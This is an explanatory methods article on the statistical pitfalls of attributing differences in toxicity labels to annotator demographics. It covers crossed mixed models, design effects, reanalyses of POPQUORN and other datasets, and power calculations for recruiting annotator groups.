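# Statistical pitfalls in attributing toxicity-label differences to annotator demographics

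## What a demographic difference in toxicity labels is, and what can be claimed about it

People who build filters for abusive language or test whether a chatbot's replies are safe depend on human labels. An annotator reads an item, which may be a short comment or a whole conversation, and gives it a label such as "not at all toxic" or "very toxic". Annotators often disagree, and many researchers have asked whether demographic groups, such as women, Black annotators or people over sixty, label the same text differently from everyone else. The answer helps show whose judgement a filter reproduces and whom a research team should recruit. It is easy to get wrong because a few hundred people can produce tens of thousands of labels, which look like far more evidence than they are.

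Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected a dataset of toxicity labels for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. One Twitter comment in it calls its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". On a scale from 0 to 4 ("extremely toxic"), two of the five annotators chose "very toxic" (3), one "moderately toxic" (2), one "slightly toxic" (1) and one "not at all toxic" (0). Disagreement is common in this dataset, where all five annotators gave the same label to only 15% of the comments.

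An analyst looks for a demographic pattern by comparing the labels with what the annotators report about themselves. In the table below, the labels for comment 1 are real, but the annotators' attributes and the labels for comments 2 and 3 are made up.

| Annotator | Gender | Age | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | woman | 18–24 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | man | 25–34 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
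| C | woman | 35–44 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | woman | 45–54 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| E | man | 25–34 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Over the three comments, the women's labels average 2.0 and the men's 1.33, so the women seem stricter. But this result depends on the gender of one annotator, E, who is lenient about everything. If E were a woman and all fifteen labels stayed the same, the women's average would be 1.58 and the men's 2.33.

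This happens because the data are crossed, meaning each annotator labels many items and many annotators label each item. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) calls this structure cross-classified and distinguishes a full version, in which every annotator labels every item, from the much more common partial one. Two labels may be similar because the same person gave them or because they are for the same comment, and these two kinds of similarity affect a demographic comparison differently. If women and men have both labelled a harsh comment, its harshness raises both averages and drops out of the difference. An annotator's strictness stays in the difference because it raises only the average for that annotator's gender.

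A simple model makes the parts visible. Write $Y_{ij}$ for the label that annotator $j$ gives to item $i$, and let $G_j$ be 1 if the annotator belongs to the group of interest and 0 otherwise. Then

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \beta G_j + a_j + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average label outside the group, $\beta$ the group difference, $a_j$ the annotator's own strictness, $b_i$ the severity of the item and $e_{ij}$ whatever remains. The terms $a_j$ and $b_i$ are random intercepts: each annotator and each item has its own baseline, and the model treats the baselines as draws from a common distribution. Asking the same five people about a thousand more comments would average out $e_{ij}$ almost completely and leave the five values of $a_j$ exactly where they were. That is why the usual formulas, which treat every label as a separate draw, go wrong here. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023),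 in *GRASP*, make the same objection to standard significance tests: each label depends on all the others from the same annotator and on all the others for the same item.

### The datasets

Much of the published evidence comes from a few datasets. They include the comments of Kumar and colleagues, which Maurer and colleagues call CTDP; the 2022 Measuring Hate Speech corpus; and the offensiveness task in POPQUORN, a 2023 corpus that Pei and Jurgens describe in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* Another is DICES-350, for which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had annotators judge the safety of conversations with a chatbot. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators across 21 countries for *D3CODE*, and the same data appear in earlier work as D3. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran one study with few posts and many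 annotators, and another with many posts and fewer annotators.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (CTDP) | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 | gender, age, race, LGBTQ+ status, religion, politics, education, parenthood, experience of toxic content |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 | gender, age, race, education, occupation, politics |
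| Measuring Hate Speech (filtered) | 3,556 | 1,385 | 4 to 5 | gender, age, race, sexuality, religion, education, income, ideology |
| DICES-350 | 350 | 104 | 104 | gender, age, race |
| D3CODE | 4,554 | 4,309 | at least 24 | gender, age, country, socio-economic status, moral values |
| Sap and colleagues, few posts | 15 | 641 | 641 | gender, race, politics, seven attitudes |
| Sap and colleagues, many posts | 571 | 173 | about 6 | the same |

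The counts come from the papers that introduced the datasets, except those for Measuring Hate Speech, which come from Maurer and colleagues. They kept only items labelled by at least three annotators who had each labelled at least ten items. They report an average of 4.0 labels per item, but their totals of 17,693 labels and 3,556 items give 5.0. Similar filtering reduced CTDP to 97,489 comments and 10,958 annotators, and D3CODE to 4,402 items, so two papers that use the same dataset may analyse different sets of annotators. The DICES-350 count excludes 19 of the 123 recruited annotators because the dataset's creators judged their work unreliable.

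Only DICES-350 and the smaller set of posts in Sap and colleagues are fully crossed. In CTDP, the same five people labelled all 20 comments in a batch, and most pairs of annotators have no comment in common. D3CODE has a similar structure with larger batches. Each participant labelled 40 items, including five control questions.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Race influences toxicity labels" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

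The most modest claim is that the women in the sample gave higher labels, on average, than the men in the sample. If both groups labelled the same items, as they did in DICES-350, comparing their averages is enough to check this. In CTDP, women and men largely read different comments, so a gap between their raw averages could come from differences between the comments.

A claim about the population extends to women and men in general, or at least to those who could have ended up in the study, so it has to account for chance in which annotators were sampled. Pei and Jurgens estimated that Black annotators rated comments 0.184 points higher than Asian annotators on a scale from 1 to 5, allowing for gender, age and education. A different draw of annotators would have produced a somewhat different estimate. The standard error, which they put at 0.045, is the typical size of that chance variation.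 A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0.10 to 0.27. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true population difference.

Statistical significance depends on the same quantities. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the population had none, and by convention a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The difference between Black and Asian annotators meets that threshold easily. Pei and Jurgens found a gap of −0.022 for women relative to men, with a standard error of 0.020 and a p-value of 0.287, so the interval of about −0.06 to 0.02 includes zero. A trivial gap becomes significant with enough data, and a large one can miss the threshold in a small study, so significance does not measure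 size. An insignificant result is therefore weak evidence of no difference unless the interval is also narrow. Both the p-value and the interval depend on the standard error being right, which is doubtful here because every significant demographic effect vanished when Maurer and colleagues refitted the POPQUORN model with a baseline for each annotator.

Standard errors do not correct for who was available to recruit. POPQUORN's annotators match the United States population in sex, age and race, but all of them had signed up to one crowdsourcing site. Kumar and colleagues used another site, Mechanical Turk, and 40% of their participants were between 25 and 34. The items are also a sample, usually a deliberately unrepresentative one. Kumar and colleagues took extra comments from the range where a pilot had shown most disagreement, Davani and colleagues drew half of theirs from around the middle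 of the toxicity scale, and Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments because they suspected that annotators' backgrounds matter most there. A demographic gap found on such items may well be smaller in ordinary online text.

The next claim is that the attribute causes the difference. Researchers can't assign race or age at random, so they have to account for confounders, which are other causes of the labels that are correlated with the attribute but aren't part of its effect. If the women in a panel happen to be older than the men, age is a confounder for gender. A mediator is a variable through which the attribute acts. Kumar and colleagues report that being LGBTQ+ multiplies the odds of calling a comment toxic by 1.644. (Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence. For someone who would otherwise flag 30% of comments, that multiplier means about 41%.) Their model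 also includes whether the person has been a target of toxic content, which by itself multiplies the odds by 1.483. If LGBTQ+ people are targeted more often because they are LGBTQ+, then 1.644 leaves out the part of the effect that runs through those experiences. Whether to leave it out depends on the research question and can't be decided by regression. Aroyo and colleagues explicitly treat demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure, which seems the safer reading of most of this literature, including papers that speak of "influence". To support a causal claim, a researcher needs measurements of the plausible confounders, a stated view of which pathways count, and an argument that nothing important is missing.

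The last claim is that knowing an annotator's gender helps to predict their label. This does not follow from a difference in averages, which can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting one person's label. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) is named after the error of inferring individual behaviour from group behaviour. In a study with 641 annotators, Sap and colleagues found that women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did, with a Cohen's d of 0.321, which means that the averages were about a third of a standard deviation apart. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen woman gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and gender accounts for about 2.5% of the variance between annotators. (Both figures are calculated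 from the published d; Sap and colleagues do not report them.)

Testing whether demographics help predict toxicity labels requires labels that the model was not trained on, and the result depends on what other information the model already has. Orlikowski and colleagues found no significant gain from adding demographics to a model that had already learned from each annotator's other labels. An attribute can also predict labels without influencing them, because one that is only correlated with a confounder will predict labels quite well for as long as that correlation holds.

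### Published findings conflict

The studies disagree most clearly about gender. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference among women, men and non-binary participants. Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between women and men, but non-binary annotators gave lower offensiveness ratings. Biester and colleagues (2022), as cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found no significant gender differences in any of four tasks. Sap and colleagues found a significant gender difference for anti-Black posts, but not for posts in African American English or posts with swearwords.

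The results on race are less consistent than they look, because the studies compared different groups. Kumar and colleagues compared all minorities with everyone else and report a small increase in the odds, by a factor of 1.126. In POPQUORN, Black annotators gave higher ratings than white annotators and Hispanic annotators gave lower ones, so a single "minority" category would have combined groups that differed from white annotators in opposite directions. The results on age are also inconsistent. In CTDP, participants aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to flag comments, and the older groups hardly differed from one another, whereas in POPQUORN people aged 60 to 64 gave the highest offensiveness ratings.

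Some of these conflicts are only apparent, because the studies use different texts, ask about different things ("toxic", "offensive", "racist", "unsafe"), and do not always compare averages. Prabhakaran and colleagues, for example, measured how much annotators in DICES-350 agreed with one another, and found significant patterns for race but none for age or gender alone. Averaging can also mask an effect. In Measuring Hate Speech, Maurer and colleagues found no effect of any single attribute, but they did find a joint effect of age and ideology, with older annotators giving lower ratings among conservatives and higher ratings among liberals.

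Other conflicts are harder to explain away because they occur within a single paper. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, which had the larger group of annotators, both gender and race were associated with how offensive people found anti-Black posts. In their second study, which covered 571 posts, neither association was significant for anti-Black posts or any other category. The second study had 173 annotators, about a fifth of them Black, and roughly six labels per post. The p-values alone are not enough to determine whether it missed real differences or the first study picked up something peculiar to its five anti-Black posts.

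## Counting annotators rather than labels

Every p-value in this literature, including the conflicting ones from the two studies by Sap and colleagues, depends on how many independent observations the analyst counts. The fifteen labels from annotators A to E averaged 2.0 for the women and 1.33 for the men. If each annotator labeled 300 comments in exactly the same pattern, there would be 1,500 labels. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with its standard error, which would be 0.06 if the analyst treated every label as independent. The gap of 0.67 is eleven times as large, so the result looks overwhelming, but the study still contains only three women and two men. If the analyst first averages each person's labels (3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 for the women, 2.33 and 0.33 for the men), the standard error is 1.05, which is larger than the gap.

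Although A's 300 labels are very good evidence about A, they are hardly any evidence about women in general. Changing the test doesn't fix this, because ordinary linear and logistic regression also treat all 1,500 labels as independent. So does the rank-sum test, a common choice for ordinal scales, which replaces the labels with their ranks. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) note in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that analysis of variance (ANOVA), the classical method for comparing several groups, can handle separate sets of dependencies but not the overlapping ones in crossed data.

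This matters because people's strictness doesn't seem to vary at random from one item to the next. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators judged whether other people's labels were valid, and some were persistently stricter than others.

### The design effect

Two quantities determine how badly the usual formulas fail. One is $m$, the number of labels per annotator. The other is $\rho$, the correlation between two labels from the same annotator after allowing for the severity of the items. If strictness has variance $\sigma_a^2$ across annotators and the leftover variation in single labels has variance $\sigma_e^2$, then

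$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

A value of 0 means that one person's labels are no more alike than labels from different people, and a value of 1 means that the person's first label fixes all the others. Write $\sigma^2$ for the sum $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2$. The average of $m$ labels from one annotator then has the variance

$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

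A formula for independent labels would give only $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and the standard error grows with its square root. Even a weak correlation can therefore make the standard error much larger when each person labels many items. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 50 labels per person, the design effect is 5.9 and the correct standard error is 2.4 times the one that assumes independence.

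The formula assumes that every annotator labels the same number of items, and uneven workloads make the problem worse. The formula also applies only to attributes that stay fixed for a given annotator, as gender and race do in these datasets. A comparison between posts with and without swearwords, all read by the same annotators, avoids this problem because each annotator's strictness affects both averages equally.

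### The POPQUORN reanalysis

Each POPUQUORN annotator rated about 50 comments. Pei and Jurgens's regression included a random intercept for each comment but not for each annotator. In an appendix, Maurer and colleagues refitted this model with and without a random intercept for each annotator, keeping the same predictors. Some of their results are below, with coefficients in points on the 1-to-5 scale and standard errors in brackets.

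| Group | Compared with | Item intercepts only | p | Item and annotator intercepts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | 0.183 (0.045) | <0.001 | 0.187 (0.160) | 0.242 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.406 (0.078) | <0.001 | −0.397 (0.279) | 0.156 |
| White | Asian | −0.105 (0.038) | 0.005 | −0.099 (0.135) | 0.463 |
| Non-binary | men | −0.235 (0.060) | <0.001 | −0.229 (0.215) | 0.288 |
| Women | men | −0.021 (0.020) | 0.296 | −0.015 (0.072) | 0.839 |
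| Aged 25–29 | over 65 | −0.300 (0.045) | <0.001 | −0.297 (0.159) | 0.064 |
| Aged 60–64 | over 65 | 0.196 (0.051) | <0.001 | 0.190 (0.180) | 0.290 |

With item intercepts alone, 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients are significant. With annotator intercepts as well, none is, and the smallest p-value is the 0.064 for people aged 25 to 29. (The age figures differ from those Pei and Jurgens published because they compared each group with the youngest annotators.)

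Adding random annotator intercepts hardly changes the demographic coefficients, but it changes how much evidence each annotator contributes. The intercepts come from a common distribution centred on zero, so the group coefficient still captures a shared difference between groups. Estimating a separate, unrestricted intercept for every annotator would absorb the demographic effect, because race never varies within a person.

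The two standard errors for Black annotators can also be used to estimate $\rho$, although neither paper includes this calculation. Dividing 0.160 by 0.045 gives 3.57 before rounding, and squaring this gives a design effect of 12.8. If $1 + 49\rho = 12.8$, then $\rho$ is about 0.24. The other 15 demographic coefficients give nearly the same value, since their standard errors all grow by a factor of between 3.55 and 3.57.

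So about a quarter of the variation among ratings of the same comment reflects lasting differences between people. For a demographic comparison, 50 ratings from one person carry about as much information as four independent ratings from four people, and 500 ratings from that person would carry only slightly more than four. If two groups in such a study did not differ, a test that treated every rating as independent would find a significant difference about 58% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

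The results on the right-hand side of the table don't rule out demographic differences in offensiveness ratings. The 95% confidence interval for Black compared with Asian annotators now runs from −0.13 to 0.50, which includes zero but also the original estimate and gaps more than twice as large. The study had too little power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a difference of that size. The interval for women is narrower, from −0.16 to 0.13, and makes a large average gap between women and men on these comments unlikely.

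The table also omits the comparison between Black and white annotators. Pei and Jurgens wrote that Black participants gave higher ratings than all other racial groups, but their regression tests this only against Asian annotators. In the refitted model, the gap between Black and white annotators is about 0.29 points. Its standard error should be smaller than those in the table, because white annotators are by far the largest group and Asian annotators are few. A rough calculation that assumes three-quarters of the panel is white and ignores the other attributes gives a standard error of about 0.10 and an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.49. The difference may therefore remain significant after the correction, but checking this would require refitting the model with white annotators as the reference group.

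The main analysis by Maurer and colleagues uses white annotators as the reference, and no annotator attribute had a clear effect on its own. But the model estimates 455 effects at once and is designed to shrink small or uncertain ones towards zero, so a modest real gap could easily disappear.

### Crossed intercepts and by-item slopes

For the right-hand columns, Maurer and colleagues used the familiar model $Y_{ij} = \mu + \beta G_j + a_j + b_i + e_{ij}$, with several demographic attributes in place of the single group indicator $G_j$. The last three terms follow normal distributions whose variances, $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the software estimates. In R, the model is written `label ~ group + (1 | annotator) + (1 | item)`. Leaving out $a_j$ moves strictness into $e_{ij}$, which the model treats as independent from label to label. This produced the small standard errors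 in the POPQUORN analysis.

This model still assumes that the group difference $\beta$ is the same for every item, which an example from Homan and colleagues makes hard to believe. A user tells a chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white annotators. Few conversations will divide the two groups this much, so the average gap depends on how many such conversations a study includes.

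A by-item slope allows for this:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + (\beta + d_i)\,G_j + a_j + b_i + e_{ij}, \qquad d_i \sim N(0, \sigma_d^2)$$

Here $d_i$ is the amount by which the gap on item $i$ departs from the average gap. In R the item term becomes `(1 + group | item)`. The slope protects against mistaking a gap on a few particular items for a gap on items of that kind in general. If $n$ annotators from each of two groups all label the same $k$ items, the estimated gap has the variance

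$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{2\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{nk}$$

Recruiting more annotators does not shrink the middle term, which depends on the number of posts. The first study by Sap and colleagues had only five anti-Black posts. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between women and men varies from post to post with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With five posts, the standard error would be at least 0.13, however many annotators rated them. With 500 posts, the middle term would contribute only 0.013. This is one way a difference could be highly significant in their first study and absent from their second.

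The same problem occurs in other fields. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would distrust a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, but many accept equally small sets of pictures or words. When its model treated the stimuli as a random sample, the standardized effects were much smaller than in the usual analysis. *Using Multilevel Mediation Model to Measure the Contribution of Beliefs to Judgments*, a paper on people's predictions of their own memory, describes the equivalent risk with participants. If a condition affects some people more than others, a model with intercepts alone can produce a spurious effect.

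Random slopes, however, are hard to estimate when each item has only five labels, and complicated models may fail to produce a stable answer. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, an experiment on accented speech, describes including all possible random intercepts as uncontroversial but reports disagreement over slopes. Some psycholinguists add as many as they can because extra slopes tend to reduce false positives, while others add only those that significantly improve the model because extra slopes may also hide real effects.

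Maurer and colleagues fitted no slopes because they saw no strong theoretical reason for them and the computation would have been impractical, since their main POPQUORN model already took more than four days without them. The first reason is less convincing than the second, because they also found that hateful words raise the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones, so the age gap varies from comment to comment. For a study of one or two attributes, where the computation is manageable, a by-item slope for the group seems the better default.

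### How earlier studies handled annotators

Maurer and colleagues list which earlier studies gave annotators and items their own intercepts. The table below includes the regression studies from their list, such as one on racist language by Larimore and colleagues (2021). It also includes three more, among them a study of sexism labels by Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*.

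| Study | Method | Annotator intercepts | Item intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | logistic regression | no | no |
| Larimore and colleagues | linear regression | no | no |
| Pei and Jurgens | linear mixed model | no | yes |
| Sap and colleagues, many posts | linear mixed model | yes | no |
| Homan and colleagues | Bayesian ordinal model | yes | yes |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | logistic mixed model | yes | yes |
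| Maurer and colleagues | Bayesian linear model | yes | yes |

A finding with a "no" in the third column may still be true. The annotators in CTDP gave about 31 labels each, so if $\rho$ were 0.24 there too, the standard errors of Kumar and colleagues would be too small by a factor of about 2.9. But with more than 17,000 annotators, many of their effects could remain significant after the standard errors are corrected. The published odds ratios alone are not enough to tell whether they would.

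The model that Sap and colleagues used has the opposite gap. It lacks item intercepts, so an annotator who happened to receive harsh posts can appear strict. With about six labels per post, this adds noise to every comparison between groups.

Mohammadi and colleagues give a second before-and-after comparison. Their data come from a 2024 competition on detecting sexism, in which six people labelled each of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets. They first fitted a logistic regression with no random terms, and all nine demographic coefficients were significant at the 0.001 level. After they added random intercepts for annotators and tweets, Latino annotators, annotators with only a high-school education and annotators living in Africa still differed significantly from the reference groups. The effects of gender, age, a master's degree and living in the Americas were no longer significant. They also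 describe Black annotators as significantly more likely to call a tweet sexist, although their table does not mark that coefficient as significant at the 0.05 level.

This comparison is harder to read than the POPQUORN one because the coefficients also change in size. A flat logistic model averages over all annotators and tweets, whereas a model with random intercepts describes the odds for a given annotator and tweet, so the same difference produces a larger coefficient in the second model. With the variances that Mohammadi and colleagues report, the second model's coefficients should be about 3.8 times as large, by a standard approximation. The coefficient for Africa goes from −0.732 to −2.865, almost exactly the expected increase, so the underlying difference has hardly changed.

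The same paper states that demographic factors account for 8% of the variance in labels, but this figure seems to be a mistake. The estimated variances are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for language, and a logistic model has a fixed residual variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29. The three estimated variances make up 92.3% of the total, the share the paper reports for its random effects. The remaining 7.7% is the residual variance, which is 3.29 whatever the demographic coefficients are, so it can't measure their influence.

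Some differences remain when the model includes both kinds of intercept. Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 judgements of chatbot conversations by 252 annotators, roughly 400 judgements each. In their model without interactions, South Asian annotators had 3.08 times the odds of white annotators of giving a less safe rating, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 2.17 to 4.39. The difference was large enough to detect with only 46 South Asian and 48 white annotators. Because the study recruited in both India and the United States, part of the difference may be due to country rather than ethnicity.

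Including annotator intercepts does not remove the need to correct for multiple tests. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) included them and found a significant gender effect, but it was no longer significant after correction.

### Annotator averages and the cluster bootstrap

An analyst can avoid fitting a mixed model by reducing each annotator's labels to one number and comparing those numbers between demographic groups. If everyone labelled the same items, the number can be the annotator's average label. If not, the analyst should first subtract from each label the average of the other annotators' labels for that item, since otherwise people who received harsher comments will look stricter. An ordinary t-test on the resulting averages then has one observation per annotator.

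Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, took roughly this approach to three sets of labels for Wikipedia comments. They computed each annotator's sensitivity (the share of toxic comments they flagged) and specificity (the share of harmless comments they left alone), then ran an ANOVA with one value per annotator. In the toxicity data, annotators over 30 flagged 15.1% of comments and younger ones 12.5%. Annotators without a bachelor's degree flagged 15.2% and those with one 12.6%. The two gaps are nearly the same size, but in the annotator-level analysis age was significant for both sensitivity and specificity, and education for neither.

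The weak point of Liu and colleagues' method is that it treats the majority vote on each comment as the correct label, so an annotator from a small group with a shared and different view of toxicity will appear to make errors. Averaging each annotator's labels avoids this problem, but it gives someone with five labels the same weight as someone with five hundred, unless the analyst adds weights. It also treats the items as fixed, so the result applies only to the items in the study.

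The cluster bootstrap keeps all the labels and changes only how the analyst estimates the uncertainty. From a panel of 262 annotators, a computer draws 262 at random with replacement, so some people may appear twice and others not at all. It takes all the labels of each person drawn, recalculates the group difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the recalculated differences is the standard error. This method also works for medians and other statistics whose standard errors have no convenient formula. Most regression software offers clustered standard errors, which do much the same by formula. Permutation tests also treat the annotator as the unit when they shuffle whole demographic profiles between people.

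Resampling only annotators again ignores the variation from choosing items, while resampling items as well tends to overstate the uncertainty. The bootstrap is also least reliable for the small groups that often interest researchers most. Homan and colleagues had ten Indigenous annotators. With ten people, the bootstrap standard error of a group mean is about 5% too small on average, and it can be much further off in any one study. If those ten happen to be more alike than Indigenous people in general, the resamples will reproduce that similarity, and the interval will be too narrow however many conversations they labelled.

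## Working out how many annotators each group needs

No analysis can make up for annotators a study never recruited. The number of annotators each group needs depends on a few variances, so a researcher with rough values for these from earlier data can calculate it before collecting any labels.

### More people or more labels

Suppose $n_1$ people from one group and $n_2$ from another each label $m$ items, and both groups see the same mix of items. With item severity subtracted, one person's average label has the variance $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/m$, as before. Averaging over a group divides this by the number of people in it. The groups consist of different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add. The last term is again the variation of the gap across $k$ items:

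$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) = \left(\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}\right)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right) + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{k}$$

With equal groups and everyone labelling every item, this is the formula for crossed data given earlier.

POPQUORN allows a rough estimate of realistic values for $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. In the refitted model, the gap between Black and Asian annotators had a standard error of 0.16 points, with about 50 ratings per person. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) gives each group's share of the dataset, which comes to roughly 20 Asian and 33 Black annotators. Together with the earlier estimate of 0.24 for $\rho$, these figures imply a $\sigma_a^2$ of about 0.30 and a $\sigma_e^2$ of about 0.96. No paper reports these two values, so every calculation below that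 uses them is approximate.

| Ratings per person | Standard error with 20 and 33 people | Standard error with 40 and 66 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Ten times as many ratings from the same 53 people would lower the standard error by less than 3%. Twice as many people with only ten ratings each would lower it by a fifth, with fewer than half the ratings of the original design. (The table leaves out $\sigma_d^2/k$, which is tiny with POPQUORN's 1,500 comments but would not be with five.)

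New annotators cost more than new labels, because someone has to find, screen and instruct them. If adding an annotator costs as much as $c$ labels, the cheapest design gives each person about $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_e^2/\sigma_a^2}$ labels. With the POPQUORN values and $c = 30$, that is ten labels each. Homan and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers with little money have each annotator rate fewer conversations, so that more annotators can rate each one.

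Pandita, Korn and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Forest vs Tree* (2026), which examined how many labels a researcher needs to tell which of two AI models matches human judgement better. They found that 1,000 labels or fewer can be enough, almost always with more than ten annotators per item. Their analysis treated a person's labels on different items as unrelated. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). They resampled real labels to create one artificial model that matched the human annotators and another with some of its labels scrambled. They then looked for the smallest number of labels at which the first model scored significantly better than the second.

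In CTDP, 500 labels seemed enough for comparing the models' accuracy against the plurality vote. When the simulation accounted for the same people labeling a whole batch of comments, the requirement rose to 2,500. In DICES-350, comparing whole label distributions still required only 1,000 labels, but the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100. CTDP has only five labels per comment, so its larger simulated panels repeat the same five people. Pandita and colleagues leave demographic subgroups, where the size of each group matters more than the total, to future work.

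This is because the smaller group contributes most of the term $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$. With 20 Asian and 33 Black annotators, recruiting another 20 Asian annotators would reduce the standard error from 0.16 to 0.13, whereas recruiting another 20 Black annotators would reduce it only to 0.15. Adding any number of Black annotators could not bring it below about 0.126. In general, comparing a group of 20 with a group of any size gives no more precision than comparing two groups of 40.

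### What a standard error of 0.16 can detect

An estimate is significant at the 0.05 level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 0.31 points when the standard error is 0.16. If the true gap were exactly 0.31, about half of all studies would land above that line and half below it. For 80% of them to land above it, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. The smallest difference that such a study can detect with 80% power is therefore

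$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.16 \approx 0.45$$

This is about 0.8 standard deviations of the annotators' average ratings, though it may look small on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, the gap between women and men on anti-Black posts was 0.32 standard deviations. A gap of that relative size in POPQUORN would be about 0.18 points.

If the true gap is 0.19, the study would find a significant difference only about 22% of the time. Estimates smaller than 0.31 can't reach significance in a study this small, so the significant ones would average 0.41, more than twice the true gap. This is an error of size. Some significant estimates would also point in the wrong direction, which is an error of sign. The table gives both for a standard error of 0.16, assuming that estimates follow a normal distribution around the true gap.

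| True gap | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.38 | 7.6 times | 19% |
| 0.19 | 22% | 0.41 | 2.1 times | 0.4% |
| 0.30 | 47% | 0.44 | 1.5 times | almost none |
| 0.45 | 80% | 0.51 | 1.1 times | almost none |

The third column hardly changes, so a significant gap found in a study of this size will tend to be about 0.4 or 0.5 points, whether the true gap is 0.05 or 0.45. If journals and readers mostly notice significant results, a literature made up of such studies will seem to show large differences, occasionally in opposite directions.

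The confidence interval for the POPQUORN study's gap between Black and Asian annotators ran from −0.13 to 0.50. For true gaps in that range, the study's power could be anything from 5% to 88%. The 22% figure assumes that the true gap equals the study's own estimate of 0.19. It would be a mistake to report it as the study's power, because power calculated from a study's own estimate only restates its p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always gives about 50%, and the refitted model's 0.242 always gives about 22%.

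Planning a new study around a significant estimate is worse, because the estimate is probably too large. A researcher who took the typical 0.41 at face value would calculate that 30 people per group are enough for 80% power. If the true gap were 0.19, the new study would have a 25% chance of finding it, and the failure would look like evidence against the first result. It is safer to start from the smallest gap that would change a decision, for instance about whom to recruit or where to set a filter's threshold. Calling that gap $\delta$, and assuming there are enough items to ignore $\sigma_d^2/k$, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

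$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/m)}{\delta^2}$$

With the POPQUORN values and a $\delta$ of 0.19, this comes to about 140 people per group with 50 ratings each, or 170 with ten ratings each, which takes about a quarter as many ratings in total.

A panel that mirrors the population needs more annotators than one with equal groups to compare those groups equally precisely. In the shares that Alipour and colleagues report, which cover only the groups they analysed, Black annotators make up 13% of POPQUORN and 4% of the Social Bias Inference Corpus, another collection of offensive posts. At the same precision, comparing Black with white annotators would take 280 people in two equal groups, about 620 in a panel with POPQUORN's proportions, and about 1,800 in one with the other corpus's proportions. Researchers who also want a representative average can recruit equal groups and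 weight the results afterwards.

### The cells of DICES-350

Aroyo and colleagues tried to recruit equal groups, aiming for 120 annotators with ten in each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. The table below shows Prabhakaran and colleagues' counts for the 104 people who remained after the exclusions. The totals in the last row and column are sums of their figures.

| Race or ethnicity | Women | Men | Gen Z | Millennial | Gen X and older | All |
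|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 21 |
| Black | 16 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| Latine | 12 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 22 |
| Multiracial | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| White | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 25 |
| All | 57 | 47 | 34 | 28 | 42 | 104 |

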